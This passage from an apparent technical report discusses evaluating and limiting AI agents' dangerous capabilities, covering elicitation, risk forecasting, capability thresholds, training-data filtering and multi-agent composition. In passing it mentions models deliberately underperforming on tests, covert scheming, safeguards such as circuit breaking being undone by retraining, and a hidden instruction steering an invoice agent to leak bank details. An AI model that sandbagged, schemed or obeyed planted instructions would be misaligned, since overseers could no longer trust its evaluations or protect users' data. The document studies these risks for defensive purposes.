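Reporting the best result can also overstate an agent's capability. If testers try twenty prompts on 100 tasks each, and the agent's true success rate is 50 per cent with each prompt, the highest score will be about 59 per cent by chance. Running the top-scoring prompt again on fresh tasks removes this error.

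### How scores rise with more effort

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives an early estimate of the gap by predicting what the best agents would score in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicted 54 per cent for agents in a basic set-up and 87 per cent for agents with optimised prompts, tools and supporting software. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the predictions were 55 and 66 per cent. Apollo Research thought the gap was probably narrower on Cybench because developers had put little effort into optimising agents for that benchmark, so the 66 per cent may understate what agents could do.

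The forecasts also had optimised agents reaching 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and basic ones in January 2028. A regulator who relied on basic set-ups would therefore notice the ability almost two years late. Some of the researchers thought the forecasts were too low because they left out the gains from letting a model compute for longer on each task.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured those gains in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual, tokens being the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When a task's history grew too long for a model to handle, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. Each model could submit up to 999 answers to a task.

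| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

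Scores on the two software benchmarks had little room to improve, partly because testers already use large budgets for them. Large starting budgets can't explain the result on HealthBench, where scores hardly changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gain differed widely between models. As budgets grew, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the later ones generally did, so a test with a fixed budget may understate the newest models' capabilities most.

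For dangerous abilities, the more worrying result is that all ten models tested on hacking were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Each of the 71 exercises required a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score is rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The final scores therefore depend on the token limit, and the models might have scored higher with more tokens, even using the same simple methods.

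In this study, a model solved a task if any of its answers was correct. That rule is too lenient for ordinary work, because a clerk who needs the right total can't pick it out of hundreds of wrong ones. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. But the lenient rule suits many kinds of misuse, because a fraudster can tell which message worked when a victim sends money. Such feedback can also help the model improve its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 9 points when the model got no feedback and by 25 when it was told whether each answer was correct.

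Extra computing does not always help. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents training other models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, scores stopped rising once success required a strategy the agent hadn't started with. This is good evidence that adding tokens alone can raise scores only so far, but someone who knows the missing strategy can write it into the prompt.

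### What 300 failures show

Even when nobody changes the set-up, a test is only a sample. Suppose testers send the invoice agent 300 fraudulent messages and it falls for none of them. If each message has a chance $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

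$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is 1 per cent. If the firm then receives 10,000 such messages, a 1 per cent success rate would mean about 100 successful frauds. To bring the expected number down to one, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a success. A fraudster who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

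The trials are often less independent than they look. If the testers wrote 30 messages and sent each one ten times, and success depends almost entirely on the wording, they have effectively run only 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then nearly 10 per cent.

The calculation also covers only messages like those in the test. A kind of message nobody thought to write might work every time, and 300 failures with other messages would be no evidence against that. Finding out whether another set-up works better requires more elicitation, because more trials only reduce the uncertainty about the set-up being tested.

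### Forecasting from near misses

A count of successes does not distinguish a message that nearly worked from one that had no chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this difference with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For one specific harmful answer, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to successive tokens, so they can find a chance of one in a million without generating a million answers.

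Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in a test and use the formula to forecast the highest probability among many more queries.

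For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, one message in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance ($10^{-6}$) of making the invoice agent leak bank details, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance ($10^{-4}$). Increasing $n$ tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 messages and 1.78 at 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 messages would then succeed about once in 60 tries, even though the testers may never have seen a leak.

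The team tried the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the worse error because they make an unsafe system look safe. Across all forecasts of the most dangerous query, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the riskiest ones.

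A factor of ten is a wide margin, but much better than no forecast beyond the test. The forecasts' main weakness is that they assume queries in use come from the same distribution as test queries. A fraudster who reads the agent's replies and improves the next message breaks that assumption. The forecasts also rest on only ten queries, so a different test sample could change them a good deal.

### Capability thresholds and tests that are too easy

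AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Several have safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous abilities. If a company finds that a model has reached a threshold, it is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or justify going ahead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes revised thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A company that says its model is below a threshold is claiming an upper limit on what the model can do.

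A company can use a benchmark to support the claim that its model hasn't crossed a capability threshold for as long as the model fails the benchmark. Suppose the threshold is completing a researcher's month-long project without help, and the hardest test tasks take a person eight hours. A model that can't do the eight-hour tasks, even after serious elicitation, almost certainly can't do the month-long project. But a model that completes them all might manage only ten-hour tasks, or it might manage two-month ones. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated. Its results then give the company no reason to think the model is below the threshold, though they don't show that the model has crossed it.

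Anthropic had this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model did so well on the company's tests of autonomous research that the tests could not rule out the next level of capability. The finding that it fell short rested mainly on a survey of 16 of the company's researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only colleague. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its finding that the risk was very low. People who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but outsiders have reason to distrust a developer's survey of its own staff. The staff can also report only on the ways they have tried using the model.

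In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated before could solve, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, which suggested that the model was an ordinary step beyond its predecessors. A trend can supply an upper limit when a test can't, but it will fail when a model is an unusually large step forward, which is when the limit matters most.

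By September, METR was relying even more on the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based a preliminary assessment mainly on background trends and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself. Even with that many benchmarks, high scores on the relevant ones would set only a lower limit on what the model can do.

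Harder tasks would help for a while. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work, and models might score near the maximum soon after the set was finished. Human performance is also becoming less useful as an upper limit. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

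The same thing has happened with chemical and biological weapons. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's findings in these areas for Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It is still unclear whether the models can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reviewers urged Anthropic to work with outside groups to develop new tests for this higher threshold, and to run more evaluations with human participants.

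A lower "early warning" threshold is meant to leave a margin for abilities that testers missed and for progress before the next test. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If reviewers with extensive access to company data can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, they also can't tell how much of the margin is left.

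### When safety depends on limited capability

A company can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, has no tendency to do so, or would be stopped by safeguards. In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined an argument that combined all three. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less faith in the safeguards and alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

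The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, their conclusion has a definite consequence for measurement. Write $c$ for the probability that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and $h$ for the probability that it would cause one if it were capable. The risk is

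$$\text{risk} = c \times h.$$

Suppose a company wants to keep the risk below 1 per cent. If good evidence about safeguards and behaviour shows that $h$ is at most 5 per cent, the company needs to show only that $c$ is below 20 per cent. If it has no reliable upper limit on $h$, it has to show that $c$ itself is below 1 per cent. With weak evidence about alignment and safeguards, the company therefore has to establish an upper limit on $c$ that is twenty times lower, and saturated tests are making upper limits harder to establish.

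Anthropic's argument about misalignment similarly depends on estimating the most its models could do. Its first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, so its score understates what it can do. Limits based on pretraining loss are attractive partly because developers can measure the loss without having to elicit any particular ability.

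The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also becomes weaker as models improve. In an earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk "for a model at this capability level", but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. If the company had underestimated the model's capability, it would also have underestimated the risk from those errors.

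Public use can supply some of the missing evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it was more confident that the risk was low because the model had already been in public use for weeks with no major incident. A release exposes a model to far more attempts, by more people and with more varied budgets, than any test can. But this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, and a model that stays inside the company, like the most capable one covered by Anthropic's August report, never acquires a public record.

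## Linking a capability to parts of the agent that can be restricted

When tests can't show that an agent's capability is below a dangerous level, its developer or the firm using it can try to lower that capability by restricting part of the agent. A framework that supports this decision needs two of the properties that Hyland and colleagues list. Component-specificity makes clear which part of the agent a limit acts on, and realisability gives developers a practical point at which to impose the limit.

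A limit can name a specific component without being easy to apply, and vice versa. "The invoice agent may plan only three steps ahead" names a component precisely, but a language model has no setting for planning depth. The firm could easily swap the model for a smaller one, but the agent's reading, arithmetic and planning would probably all get worse, and the firm would not know which change had made the agent safer.

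Whether a limit can be put into practice also depends on who wants to impose it. A firm that rents a model can change the agent's permissions and the software around the model, but only the developer can change the training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the surrounding software, so only limits built into the weights have a chance of lasting.

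### Six components and their limits

Hyland and colleagues divide an agent into six components and name existing methods for limiting each. Applied to the invoice agent, one method for each component might work like this:

| Component | Method | On the invoice agent | Where someone imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Input filtering | A filter passes on only the invoice itself and deletes the rest of the email | Software around the model |
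| Action | Permissions | The payment tool rejects account numbers that are not in the firm's records | The tool |
| Memory | Context limit | The software clears the model's working text after every invoice | Software around the model |
| Internal representations | Compression | The model has to summarise each supplier in a few numbers, with no room for personal details | Training |
| Planning | Computing budget | The model may write at most 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each invoice | Settings at run time |
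| Goals | Impact penalty | The agent loses reward whenever it changes a record unrelated to the invoice | Training |

Some of these components are much easier to isolate than others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design as a language model that reasons and plans, connected to separate modules for perception, action and memory. An engineer can restrict a module where it connects to the model. Internal representations and goals have no separate module because they are spread through the model's weights along with everything else it has learned.

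Limits on action are the most precise. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague, naming the disease in the subject line. Each step is reasonable on its own, and nobody has attacked the agent.

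Doshi and colleagues propose a checker outside the agent that intercepts every tool call. Each piece of data carries a label such as "private". The checker blocks private data from reaching the email tool, requires a message to every participant after a meeting moves, lets routine messages through and asks the user about doubtful ones. They wrote a formal model of this system and had a program search every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent but none when they were applied, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The result covers a simplified model rather than a working agent, and it assumes that the labels are right. But the protection doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so a more capable model would not weaken it, though it might weaken an instruction to be discreet.

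Even a limit on a separate module, such as memory, can change what the agent tends to do. When an agent's working text grows too long, the software often summarises the older part, and Li and colleagues warn that the summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They also cite a study in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70 per cent once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens.

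### Equal scores with different causes

The two chess programs described by Hyland and colleagues show why a score can't tell an engineer which component to restrict. One program looks up positions it has stored, and the other calculates ahead. Suppose that each wins 50 of 100 games against the same opponents, and that a tester then restricts one resource at a time:

| Program | Wins, unrestricted | Wins, half the stored positions | Wins, half the thinking time |
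|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Engine | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from how the programs work. A regulator who wanted to keep both programs at their current strength would have to monitor the size of one's memory and the speed of the other's hardware.

### Testing what a component contributes

To find out which capabilities depend on a component, testers restrict that component, hold the rest of the agent fixed and measure every capability in the profile. Let $b_j$ be the limit on component $j$ and $C_i$ the agent's level on capability $i$. The effect of the restriction is

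$$\Delta_{ij} = C_i\big(do(b_j = \text{tight})\big) - C_i\big(do(b_j = \text{loose})\big).$$

A good limit greatly reduces the dangerous capability and barely affects the capabilities the job requires. Testers who measure only the dangerous capability can't tell a good limit from one that has ruined the agent. For example, a limit that makes an invoice agent produce gibberish would also prevent it from committing fraud.

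When a test removes one part of an agent and holds the rest fixed, the result depends on whether the agent can still use something else in its place. The agent in the earlier example catches 90 per cent of duplicate invoices with its memory and perhaps 88 per cent without it, because it can search the payment history. If the firm also blocked access to that history, the agent might catch only 5 per cent. The fall of 85 points, which statisticians call a direct effect, measures how much the memory contributes when nothing can replace it. The fall of 2 points, called a total effect, is what the firm will see if it clears the memory and changes nothing else.

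The compensation is welcome here because the firm wants to catch duplicates. When the capability is dangerous, a test that holds everything else fixed will overstate how much protection the restriction provides. Testers should then keep the firm's settings fixed but let the agent, and anyone trying to misuse it, make full use of whatever remains.

### When other resources make up the loss

Consider a limit on planning that cuts an agent's success at some harmful task from 40 per cent to 20. If the agent can try three times, the attempts are independent, and someone can check which result works, the chance of at least one success is

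$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488,$$

or about 49 per cent. The restricted agent now does better than the unrestricted one did with a single try. To keep the chance below 20 per cent over $n$ tries, the limit would have to push success on each try down to

$$p = 1 - 0.8^{1/n},$$

which is 7.2 per cent for three tries and 0.22 per cent for a hundred.

Retries help much less if nobody can check the results, because someone who picks one of three answers blindly has the same 20 per cent chance of success as with a single attempt. They also don't help if attempts at the same task always succeed or fail together. An agent that always completes one task in five and never completes the other four will still have completed only 20 per cent of them after a hundred tries at each. By repeating each task several times, testers can distinguish this agent from one that has a 20 per cent chance on every task, which they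 can't do from an average over single attempts.

A limit on total computing is harder to get around than a limit on each attempt. If the planning limit works by halving the computing for each attempt, three attempts use one and a half times the original amount. An agent limited to the original amount in total gets two attempts and succeeds 36 per cent of the time. An agent limited to half that amount gets one attempt, so its success rate stays at 20 per cent.

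### Making a network narrower

Restricting a capability inside a model is also hard because a network may be unable to learn a narrow skill in isolation. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with an artificial puzzle. A small network receives 64 zeros and ones, plus four switches. Each switch stands for a hidden set of four positions. When one switch is on, the network has to say whether the number of ones in its four positions is odd or even. When all four are on, it has to give a single answer for all 16 positions combined.

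The researchers trained 40 networks on the four simple tasks as well as the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task, usually within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. The successful networks probably worked out the four simple answers first and then combined them, which is much easier than finding a pattern across 16 positions at once.

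If useful skills build on one another in this way, a developer who wants a model that can only check invoices may have to train a general model first and then remove its other skills. Michaud and colleagues stress that their puzzle is contrived and that some narrow systems learn from narrow data. Driving software, for instance, doesn't need training on a large body of text first.

They then tried removing skills. To measure a neuron's importance for the skill they wanted to keep, they switched off that neuron alone and recorded how much the network's error changed. They deleted the least important neurons and retrained the network briefly. On the puzzle, the unwanted skill was often still partly recoverable even when they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill. It worked better to train the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushes whole groups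 of weights towards zero. After that training, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

The result for a real language model is more discouraging. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. After moderate retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important. The importance scores estimate each part's direct effect, and they poorly predicted what the network could do once the remaining parts had adapted. A more sophisticated way of choosing parts might do better. The team tested the pruned model only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether it had become more specialised or only smaller.

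### Filtering the training data

A developer can also prevent a model from learning something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on the same collection without documents related to biological weapons. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the missing documents were nearly the only difference between them.

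The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strict version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from the final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, and only 5 per cent of that stage's documents were removed. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

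The researchers had to fix their multiple-choice test because a program that always chose the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they made a second version in which the model never saw the options together. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. General tests of knowledge, common sense and reading showed no loss of ability outside biology.

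The limit was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning it. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, but the same retraining did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

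But the filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in front of each of 1,000 questions. The filter had removed stored facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so a search tool could make up for much of the loss. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the passage, so it makes sense to combine the two methods. However, no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could read the passage without the model's help, so the extra danger may be small.

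The team also trained models on false information about biological threats, expecting their scores to fall further. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess. A developer who didn't test the models after this training could have released them believing it had reduced their knowledge of biological threats.

This is the best evidence so far that developers can remove one kind of knowledge and keep the rest. But the models were far smaller than today's best and were tested with questions about facts. Building a weapon also takes practical skills that such a test doesn't measure.

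### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot applied a similar limit to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to publish. Before releasing the model, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

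Only the comparison between 90.5 and 81 isolates the effect of the cuts, because K3.1 Pro also had much more training than K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which would matter to an attacker with a single chance. But an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked and try again if it hasn't, and two independent tries at 81 per cent would succeed 96 per cent of the time. Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57 points to K3's score, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of them.

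One reason may be that the filtering came late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before any training began. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model shares K3's base and differs mainly in its later training, so the filter could hardly have removed what the base already knew. K3 could already do harm. In tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, published by the US standards agency NIST, it reached on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

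Another possible reason is that hacking relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Constantin reports that the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. But he gives no coding score for the version without the cuts, so it is hard to judge how much the cuts reduced useful ability.

Independent tests suggest that the released model is still a capable attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the institute's hardest exercise. Moonshot's limit is realisable, since the company imposed it, and the controlled comparison shows that it had an effect, but the model kept much of the ability that the limit was meant to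 reduce.

### Watching for the skills that come first

If a dangerous capability is hard to remove once a model has it, developers could look for the smaller skills that the model must have first. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies build their safety policies around these "precursory capabilities" instead of loosely worded thresholds. Its main example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. A company would track the skills that lead up to scheming and treat the last ones as "penultimate" red lines. Standards bodies such as ISO would maintain a common list so that outsiders could check every company against the same tests.

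The idea has a simple mathematical basis. If a harmful task $D$ requires every one of the skills $S_1, \dots, S_n$, then

$$P(D) \le \min_i P(S_i).$$

Suppose an invoice fraud requires a false story that stays consistent over five emails, and the agent manages such a story in at most 3 per cent of attempts. The fraud can't succeed more often than that, even if the agent is excellent at everything else. Testers can therefore set an upper limit on the agent's success rate at a harmful task without staging the task. Success on every required skill would not show that the agent can commit the fraud, because it might be unable to combine the skills.

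The inequality holds only if the skill is necessary, which is hard to establish because agents can compensate for a missing skill. An agent that can't keep up a story for five emails might instead copy a supplier's genuine letter and change one digit of the account number. To test whether a skill is necessary, researchers have to remove it and search for other ways the agent could cause the same harm.

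The puzzle experiment by Michaud and colleagues comes close to such a test. Without practice on the four simple tasks, none of the 40 networks learned the combined one. This is evidence that the networks needed the simple tasks to learn the combined one within the available training, but it doesn't show that no network could do the combined task without them. The result suggests that developers could sometimes block a complex skill by withholding practice on simpler ones. But outside the laboratory, the simpler skills are likely to include reading, planning and programming, which customers pay for, so a red line drawn at those skills would stop nearly every useful model.

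### Whether useful and dangerous abilities can be separated

Hyland and colleagues consider this objection to their own proposal: planning, persuasion and technical knowledge serve both good and bad purposes, so an engineer may be unable to remove a danger without removing the usefulness. The invoice agent needs the same information about genuine invoices that a forger would use. A model that can find a flaw in a program to repair it can also do much of an attacker's work.

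The experiments suggest that the objection is stronger for some abilities than for others. O'Brien and colleagues separated specialised facts from general knowledge quite cleanly, because most of those facts appear in documents that a filter can recognise. Moonshot had much less success with hacking, but the comparison is unfair because it started late.

In their reply, Hyland and colleagues accept that restricting agents is not a complete answer to dual use. They propose separating the things that must combine before an ability does harm: knowledge from authority, planning from execution, access from communication, and proposal from approval. The invoice agent may have all the knowledge needed to commit fraud, but it can only propose payments, which a clerk must approve. If the firm also blocks the agent from sending email whenever it has suppliers' bank details open, a stranger's hidden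 instruction can't make it email them. Neither measure requires finding the part of the model that holds its knowledge of fraud, and both leave the agent's ability to check invoices intact.

Access controls can also restrict an agent's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A model's ability to use information from a passage it is given weakens filtering as a safeguard for published models, but here it would let a vaccine researcher use the sensitive material with a model that lacks dangerous knowledge by default.

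This kind of separation requires real checks. A clerk who approves every payment without looking adds no protection, and Doshi and colleagues point out that people get used to confirmation requests when they receive too many. Separation also does little when the model's answer is itself harmful, as with instructions for a weapon, because the model needs no further authority once it has given them.

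The reply is weakest for models with published weights. A firm can withhold authority from an agent because it owns the payment queue, but anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can connect it to whatever tools they like. Moonshot could impose limits on downloaders only through the weights, where limits are hardest to confine to a single ability.

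## Predicting what agents can do together

A firm that separates knowledge from authority usually ends up with several agents, each able to do part of the job. Before connecting them, the firm needs to know what they could do as a group. Compositionality is the requirement that a framework make this prediction possible. Let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be the measured capabilities of the separate agents, and let $G$ be the rules of their interaction: who can send what to whom, what they share and who decides. A compositional framework provides a function $F$ such that

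$$C_{\text{group}} = F(C_1, \dots, C_n;\ G).$$

Hyland and colleagues call for an "algebra of agent composition" that would supply $F$ for each kind of interaction, but nobody has one yet. Part of the difficulty is that agents write their messages as they work, whereas ordinary software modules exchange data in formats that engineers fix in advance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that this difference undermines two assumptions behind testing in stages: that an agent will behave in the group as it did in its own test, and that the group's behaviour follows from its members and their specified interactions. On this view, testers have to establish confidence again after assembling the system.

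### Four simple rules

Several simple candidates for $F$ work in some cases and fail in others:

| Rule | Prediction for the group | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | It does as well as its best member | A reliable router gives each task to the best agent for it | One agent can read only invoices and the other only orders, so neither can match them alone |
| Sum | Its output is the total of its members' outputs | The agents work through separate piles of invoices | Every payment has to wait for the same clerk |
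| Product | Its chance of finishing a chain of steps is the product of the chances at each step | Errors at different steps are independent and nobody corrects them | One blurred scan spoils every step, or a checker catches mistakes |
| Convex hull | Its profile is the smallest shape without dents around its members' profiles | Someone wants a rough picture of how specialists cover a task | The agents can't exchange messages, which leaves the hull unchanged |

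*Raven* (2026) proves a version of the case against the maximum rule, in which two agents each see part of the information and can solve the task only together. A single agent with access to both parts could also solve it, so the gain comes from having all the information and doesn't require a group.

The sum rule also leaves out the work of coordination. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, while each team's total kept growing with its size.

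The product rule shows how quickly small errors add up. If an invoice passes through five agents, and each does its step correctly 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

Now add a checker that catches four errors in five and allows one retry. A step then succeeds if it is right the first time, or if the checker catches the error and the retry works:

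$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988, \qquad 0.988^5 \approx 0.94.$$

Unlimited retries would raise the result only to 95 per cent, because most of the remaining failures are errors that the checker misses. The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that a retry is independent of the first attempt. If the retry isn't independent, the checker can at least send the invoice to a clerk.

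### Voting and shared errors

Instead of dividing the work, a firm can have several agents answer the same question and follow the majority. Suppose three agents judge whether an invoice matches its order, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78.$$

This is a small case of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that the majority's accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the voters are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, judge independently and choose between two options. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right only 35 per cent of the time.

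If the three agents always make the same errors, the majority vote is the same as any one agent's answer, and accuracy stays at 70 per cent. Over 100 invoices, the agents make 90 errors in total. If no two agents err on the same invoice, the majority is always right. If the errors always come in pairs, the majority is wrong on 45 invoices, and accuracy falls to 55 per cent. Three agents with identical scores can therefore have a group accuracy anywhere from 55 to 100 per cent, and no rule can predict it from their separate scores alone.

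Adding voters doesn't remove the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the correlation between voters' errors is $\gamma$, the vote share of $n$ voters is only as stable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Shared weaknesses can also put a floor under the error rate. Suppose every agent is right on 80 per cent of typed invoices but only 30 per cent of handwritten ones, and one invoice in five is handwritten. Each agent is right 70 per cent of the time overall. As the group grows, the majority becomes right on nearly every typed invoice and wrong on nearly every handwritten one, so its accuracy approaches 80 per cent and never gets near 100.

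Language models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but on average 87 per cent of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors, so a firm that buys the three best models may find their errors less independent than it expects.

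Voting can still help when agents share one underlying model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that ran on the same model but received different inputs. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any single classifier.

Testers can predict how agents will perform together when they measure how much the agents' errors overlap. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. On questions held back from the fit, the model predicted the losses from voting. To use a method like this, testers have to give all the agents the same cases and keep every answer, because average scores don't show which errors coincide.

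### When two safe sets of tools are unsafe together

Some actions require several tools at once. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this with a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several points and applies only when all of them are present. An ordinary graph can't express this requirement because each arrow starts from a single point, so having one thing is enough to get the next. Spera uses "capability" for anything from a reasoning model to a database connection, so the term also covers affordances.

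The definitions are short:

- $V$ is the set of all capabilities. Under a rule $(S, T)$, anyone who has everything in $S$ can get everything in $T$.
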